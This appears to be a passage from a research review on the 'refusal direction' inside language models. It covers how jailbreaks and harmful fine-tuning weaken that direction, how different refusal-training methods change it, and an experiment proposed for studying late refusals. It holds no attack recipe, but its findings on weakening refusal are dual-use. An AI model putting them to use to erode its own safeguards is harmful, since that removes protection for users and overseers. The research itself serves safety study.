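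Most of the internal measurements were taken before the reply began. Xie and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt to show how jailbreaks weaken it. The SafeHold researchers examined the first six tokens of a reply by Llama-3.1-8B, using a tool that converts the activations at each layer into the words they make most likely. In the later layers, these were refusal words in the original model, compliance words after harmful fine-tuning, and refusal words again with SafeHold. But each model was writing different words, so this mostly confirms that a model represents refusal words while it is refusing.

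Comparing the direction before and after training is also difficult because training can change it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse, and each method gave a different refusal direction. Even models with similar directions could behave differently. They trained one version of Gemma-2-9B to imitate example replies and another using preferred and rejected replies. The two versions' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers, but the version trained by imitation gave harmful answers to 31.0% of the requests in one test, while the other gave none. Part of that difference may come from their training data, which was similar but not identical.

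The direction may also depend on how refusals begin. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that, in a 1-billion-parameter model, training on the first token of refusals explains the resulting refusal direction. Training a model to refuse mid-answer could therefore produce a partly different direction, which a measurement using the old direction would miss.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) shows how to check whether training has changed a model's response to a refusal vector. The method adds a refusal vector from an early stage of training to later versions of the model. If the old vector has no effect, the model may have lost the ability to respond to refusal vectors, or the direction may have moved. Repeating the test with a vector computed from the later version distinguishes these two cases. In most cases the old and new vectors had similar effects, but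 the study computed them at the last token before the reply, so the result may not hold for vectors computed during a compliant reply.

The same check could work inside a response. Researchers could give the versions Xie and colleagues trained with and without harmful openings the same harmful answers, placed after both harmful and harmless requests, and measure the old and new directions at each token. If the difference in these measurements between harmful and harmless requests lasted longer in the version that learned to refuse late, training would have kept the signal from weakening as quickly. If it faded equally fast in both versions, the model must have learned to refuse in another way, perhaps by reacting to the harmful text itself or by needing less of the signal.
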